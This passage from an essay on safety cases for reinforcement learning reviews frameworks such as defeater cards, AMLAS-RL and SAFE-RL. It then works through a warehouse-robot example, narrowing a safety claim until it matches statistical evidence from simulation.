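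A defeater is useful only if it is specific. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a standard form that covers what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it applies, and how the developers will deal with it. In their example, a drone combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. The safety case assumed that more sensors meant more reliable detection, but combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their shared errors. The problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions, in conditions such as glare or partial cloud. The remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too near the sun. Some drone models can't do this, so the form also records the remaining risk of missing an aircraft.

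### Safety cases for reinforcement learning

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) gives an early outline of a safety argument for systems that keep learning while in use. Its top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, rests on four sub-claims. For a warehouse robot, these would be that its current behavior is safe, that any change it learns is also safe, that it can move safely into a fail-safe state if either condition fails, and that the fail-safe state is itself safe. The last sub-claim would be false for a robot that stops in front of a fire exit. The paper offers no evidence for any of the sub-claims, but it lists seven open problems, including whose values should determine what is acceptable and which warning signs should make a system stop.

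*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of outline into a procedure called AMLAS-RL. It adapts AMLAS, an existing method for machine learning components that train on fixed datasets. The procedure has six stages, each producing part of the safety argument. The paper demonstrates it on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending long in unsafe zones.

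| Stage | What the developers produce | Vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements | Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones, collide in at most 10% of missions |
| 2. Requirements | The same requirements in a form that suits the learned component | No change, because the policy controls the whole vehicle |
| 3. Data management | Plans for training, internal tests and independent verification | Random layouts, plus verification tests that start near the obstacle |
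| 4. Learning | A trained policy and internal test results | 1,000 tests: 60.2% reached the goal, 15.9 steps in unsafe zones on average, 7.6% collided |
| 5. Verification | Results from a separate team | 500 random tests: 60.8%, 15.5 steps, 5.4%. 250 tests near the obstacle: 57.6%, 23.5 steps, 7.6% |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole system and a log of its errors | Described but not carried out |

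The procedure's best feature is that the developers cannot see the verification plan while they build the policy. In the example, the separate team found a weakness that random tests had not revealed. Near the obstacle, the vehicle did not meet its targets for reaching the goal and for time spent in unsafe zones, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3.

The test results support the individual verdicts less well. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 tests has a 95% interval from about 57% to 63%, so it doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 60%. The 57.6% success rate near the obstacle has an interval from about 51% to 64%, so it doesn't establish that the true rate is below 60%. The requirement for unsafe zones sets a limit of 20 steps for each mission, but the test results include only the average, which is 16, and many missions could still exceed the limit.

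Two printed formulas also contain errors that would matter if they were in the software. One pair of checks swaps the labels for reaching the goal and colliding, so it would require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reward formula subtracts a penalty that is already negative, which would reward the vehicle for crashing. The results suggest the software was correct, but a reviewer should compare such formulas with the code.

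The example shows that a team can follow the first five stages for one policy in one simulator. It includes no repeated training runs, so it provides little evidence about the training method. Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator represents the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, and they leave a physical robot to future work. They also describe an earlier safety case for a small physical car, the Quanser QCar. That safety case used only three AMLAS stages and began after the learned component existed.

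*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework called SAFE-RL, in which developers answer 17 questions instead of defending a claim. The questions fall under three goals: readiness for real conditions, risk management and human control. One question is whether the system can detect situations unlike those in its training. Developers must support each answer with evidence or an explanation.

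Three people applied the questions to their own projects. The abstract describes all three as small-drone applications, but the text describes two for drones, on avoiding obstacles and saving battery power, and one for small ground vehicles. Two of the people were co-authors, and the third was an outside expert who had helped revise the framework. When asked about unfamiliar situations, the developer of the battery project replied, "I don't have a complete answer for this," and then assumed that the drone would already have some way to detect anomalies. The question exposed a gap, but the published table still gives that answer a check mark. The exercise showed that developers can answer the questions, but it did not test whether the answers were correct or whether the framework made any system safer.

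### A claim about the warehouse robot, from first draft to decision

Suppose researchers have a new method for training warehouse robots to avoid people. Five policies had an average cost of 8 against a budget of 10 (these numbers are invented), and the researchers wrote in their first draft, "Our method trains robots to work safely around people." Five policies in one simulator can't represent every hazard, warehouse and future training run that this claim covers.

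The researchers first need to define the harm. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* notes that opinions may differ about what is safe enough, and recommends involving a range of people. After talking to packers, the owner and a safety engineer, the researchers define a serious collision as contact with a person at a peak force above 100 newtons. They stage 40 such collisions in the simulator, which misses the six fastest because it checks for contact too rarely. They fix the contact checking before training any more policies.

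Next, the researchers write down the decision that the results will inform, which is whether to begin a supervised trial in one warehouse. The robot would have a hardware speed limiter, and a supervisor would hold a stop button. They call a policy unsafe if it has a serious collision in more than 1 in 1,000 ten-minute shifts. They will recommend the trial only if they are 95% confident that at most 10% of training runs yield an unsafe policy.

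They then fix all the training settings, train 60 new policies and test each for 3,000 shifts, or 180,000 in total. Of these policies, 59 have no serious collisions and one has 14. With one failure in 60 runs, the 95% upper bound p on the share of runs that fail this test comes from

(1 − p)^60 + 60p(1 − p)^59 = 0.05, which gives p = 7.7%

An unsafe policy has up to a 5% chance of passing the test, so the bound on the share of unsafe policies is 7.7% / 0.95 = 8.1%, which meets the threshold. A second failed run would have raised the bound to 10.7%, and the researchers would not have recommended the trial.

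The test shifts use randomly generated floor plans with aisles at least 1.5 meters wide, up to 12 workers and a floor friction coefficient of at least 0.5. In a separate test at 0.4, which represents a wet floor, 23 of the 60 policies have serious collisions.

The researchers also check other explanations for the low collision rate. Ten policies trained on reward alone deliver 20 parcels per shift and have 40 serious collisions per 1,000 shifts, so a harmless environment doesn't explain the low rate. The new policies deliver 18 parcels per shift and have 0.08 serious collisions per 1,000 shifts. Inactivity doesn't explain the result either, because using the reward-only policies on 90% of shifts and parking the robot on the rest would also average 18 parcels per shift, but with 36 serious collisions per 1,000 shifts. To check whether the robots avoid collisions only because they don't reach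 people, the researchers run another 100 shifts for each of the 59 good policies, with the robot starting beside a worker, and find no serious collisions.

Finally, people who have not seen the collision counts watch recordings of 200 shifts without a serious collision. In nine of them, a parcel falls close to a worker. The researchers have no measure of that hazard, so they remove the word "safely" and write:

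"We trained 60 policies with fixed settings and tested them in simulated warehouses with aisles at least 1.5 meters wide, up to 12 workers and a friction coefficient of at least 0.5. With 95% confidence, at most 8.1% of training runs under these conditions yield a policy that has a serious collision with a person in more than 1 in 1,000 ten-minute shifts. Many policies failed on wetter floors. We did not measure harm from falling parcels or test the policies around real workers. The results support a supervised trial with a speed limiter, but not unsupervised use."

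The claim is followed by a list of the defeaters that remain:

| Defeater | Response | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Real workers may step in front of the robot once they learn that it brakes | Record every close approach during the trial | Habits that take longer than the trial to develop |
| The real camera may lag | Measure the lag and repeat the simulated tests with it | Lags that occur only occasionally |
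| The speed limiter changes how the robot moves | Repeat the 3,000-shift test with the limiter on | Differences between the real limiter and the simulated one |
| Parcels may fall on people | Keep workers out of the robot's aisle while it carries a load | Workers who ignore the rule |
| Nobody knows why one training run failed | Test every new policy for 3,000 shifts and discard those with a serious collision | Unsafe policies that pass by luck, fewer than 1 in 200 of those that pass |

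A robot that works an eight-hour day completes 48 ten-minute shifts, so at a rate of 1 serious collision per 1,000 shifts, it would have one about every 21 working days. Few warehouses would accept that. The trial is reasonable only because bench tests show that no contact exceeds 100 newtons with the limiter on. The limiter and the supervisor therefore provide most of the protection in the trial, and the simulated results mainly show that the policy is good enough to try.

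Suppose the owner and workers would accept unsupervised use if each robot had at most one serious collision in ten years. At one shift a day and 250 working days a year, that is one in 2,500 shifts. By the formula for clean records, showing this for one policy takes about 7,500 shifts without a serious collision, or 30 robot-years on a real floor. Simulation could supply that many shifts much faster, but the researchers would need strong evidence that simulated and real collision rates agree.

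### Matching the wording to the evidence

The same reasoning gives a rough guide to what authors can write. Each row in this table applies only if the authors also have the evidence from earlier rows that is relevant to the claim.

| Evidence | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| Average costs from several training runs per method, with intervals and equal effort spent on tuning | "Lower mean cost than the baselines in these simulated tasks" |
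| Thousands of new test episodes for one fixed policy | "This policy exceeds the cost budget in at most 1% of episodes in this simulator" |
| Dozens of new training runs with fixed settings | "At most 8% of training runs yield a policy that exceeds this rate in this simulator" |
| Staged hazards and an independent measure of harm | "Serious collisions" in place of "cost" |
| Comparisons with inactive, unskilled and reward-only policies | "Avoids serious collisions while doing its work" |
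| Tests in environments that played no part in training or tuning | "In simulated warehouses within these limits" |
| Tests with the shield on and off | "The policy avoids collisions without the shield," or "the policy and shield together avoid them" |
| A trial with real machines and people | "Had no serious collisions in 5,000 shifts in this building" |
| An agreed level of tolerable risk, evidence that the whole system meets it, independent review, and monitoring after deployment | "Acceptably safe for this use" |

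No row supports the unqualified claim "learns safe policies". Authors who want a short title phrase can use "fewer simulated collisions" instead.

### Finding the weakest inference

A claim usually needs all four inferences to hold, so a reviewer should concentrate on the weakest one. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) considered a small argument with seven parts, all of which had to be true. They needed 99.3% confidence in each part to be 95% confident in the conclusion, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If a reviewer's confidence in a claim's scoring, sampling, extrapolation and decision inferences is 99%, 95%, 60% and 90%, and these are independent, the reviewer's confidence in the claim is 51%. Perfect evidence for scoring would raise it only to 51.3%, but raising extrapolation to 90% would bring it to 76%. Barrett and colleagues found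 such numbers hard to estimate credibly, so the numbers are more useful for choosing which inference to examine than for deciding whether to accept the claim.

A reviewer can work through a paper in five steps:

1. Restate the claim in full, including whether it concerns a policy, a method or a system, and which harm, conditions and decision it covers.
2. Sort the evidence by inference and check that each item exists and supports what the authors infer from it. If they write that they have dealt with every hazard in their log, read the log.
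3. For each inference, write down the most plausible defeater in specific terms.
4. Find the inference whose defeater the evidence answers least well.
5. Ask for evidence on that inference or for a narrower claim that doesn't depend on it, then repeat the steps with the revised claim.

Sorting the evidence by requirement can reveal gaps that are hard to see in a long document. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) traced 74 claims in OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5 to 22 implied requirements. Twenty-nine of the claims concerned a single requirement, about biological and chemical capabilities, while only one concerned fairness. Another requirement, on users' emotional dependence, described plans for research instead of anything the model should do.

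Which inference is weakest depends on the claim. In the warehouse researchers' first draft, sampling is weak because there were only five training runs, but extrapolation is weaker because nobody has tested the robot outside the simulator. A reviewer who asked for 55 more training runs would not be addressing the weakest step. If the researchers add "in this simulator" to the claim, sampling may become the weakest step, and it would then be sensible to ask for the extra runs. For the AMLAS-RL vehicle, scoring is the weak step in the claim about unsafe zones, and it would be easy to fix. The developers planned to record the time in unsafe zones for every mission, so they could count the missions that exceeded 20 steps.

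SCSC advises reviewers to be specific, since "lack of coverage" is more useful to authors than "insufficient argument". A comment like "you tested no floor with a friction coefficient below 0.5" would be even more useful.

### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

Critics object that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because they start from the conclusion that the system is safe and invite their writers to collect support for it. The best-known example is the safety case for a British Nimrod military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Hawkins quotes the official review, which called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that keeping this bias out entirely is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Habli, Alexander and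 Hawkins support safety cases, but in *Safety Cases* they call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism and describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor.

Several safeguards make it harder to argue for a conclusion chosen in advance. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for modernizing safety cases, includes a systematic search for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws. Such reviewers can change the reasoning even when they accept the conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. Thresholds set in advance also help, because the warehouse researchers could not have lowered their standard unnoticed after a second failed run.

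Authors can still get around these safeguards. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors list and answer many minor defeaters but leave out the serious ones. Reviewers can guard against this by writing their own list before they see the authors' list. If the authors' list omits the reviewers' most serious defeater, the authors probably searched poorly. An organization could also test its reviewers by planting a known flaw in a practice safety case, such as an average cited as evidence that every episode stays within a limit, and counting how many reviewers find it.

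A research paper without a safety case has the same bias, because its authors also want their method to look safe. But its readers have to reconstruct the assumptions before they can challenge them. Writing the assumptions down makes errors such as those in the AMLAS-RL formulas easier to find, though whether it also leads to fewer accidents is an open empirical question.

### The burden on a research paper

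Another objection is that no ordinary research group can do all this. Training 60 policies may be feasible in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot. A paper about a new algorithm may also have no intended use for which anyone could define tolerable harm. If reviewers demanded a full safety case from every paper, they would block useful early work and favor the best-funded laboratories.

The strength of a claim should match the evidence for it. A group with five training runs and one simulator can publish "lower mean cost than the baselines in these simulated tasks" if its comparison is sound, without a trial, force threshold or safety case. Barrett and colleagues likewise say that developers can make a strong claim with less confidence or a weaker one with more. Hawkins also asks authors to concentrate on defeaters that could seriously threaten the argument instead of listing every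 trivial one. A short paper may need only a paragraph that names the harm measured, the number of training runs, the range of conditions and the most serious unanswered defeater.

Narrow claims put authors at a disadvantage if broad claims impress reviewers and readers more. A group that writes "fewer simulated collisions" may lose attention to a competitor that writes "safe" on the same evidence. Journals and conferences can reduce that disadvantage by applying the same standard to every paper and by treating an openly reported limit, such as the failures on wet floors, as a result instead of a reason for rejection.
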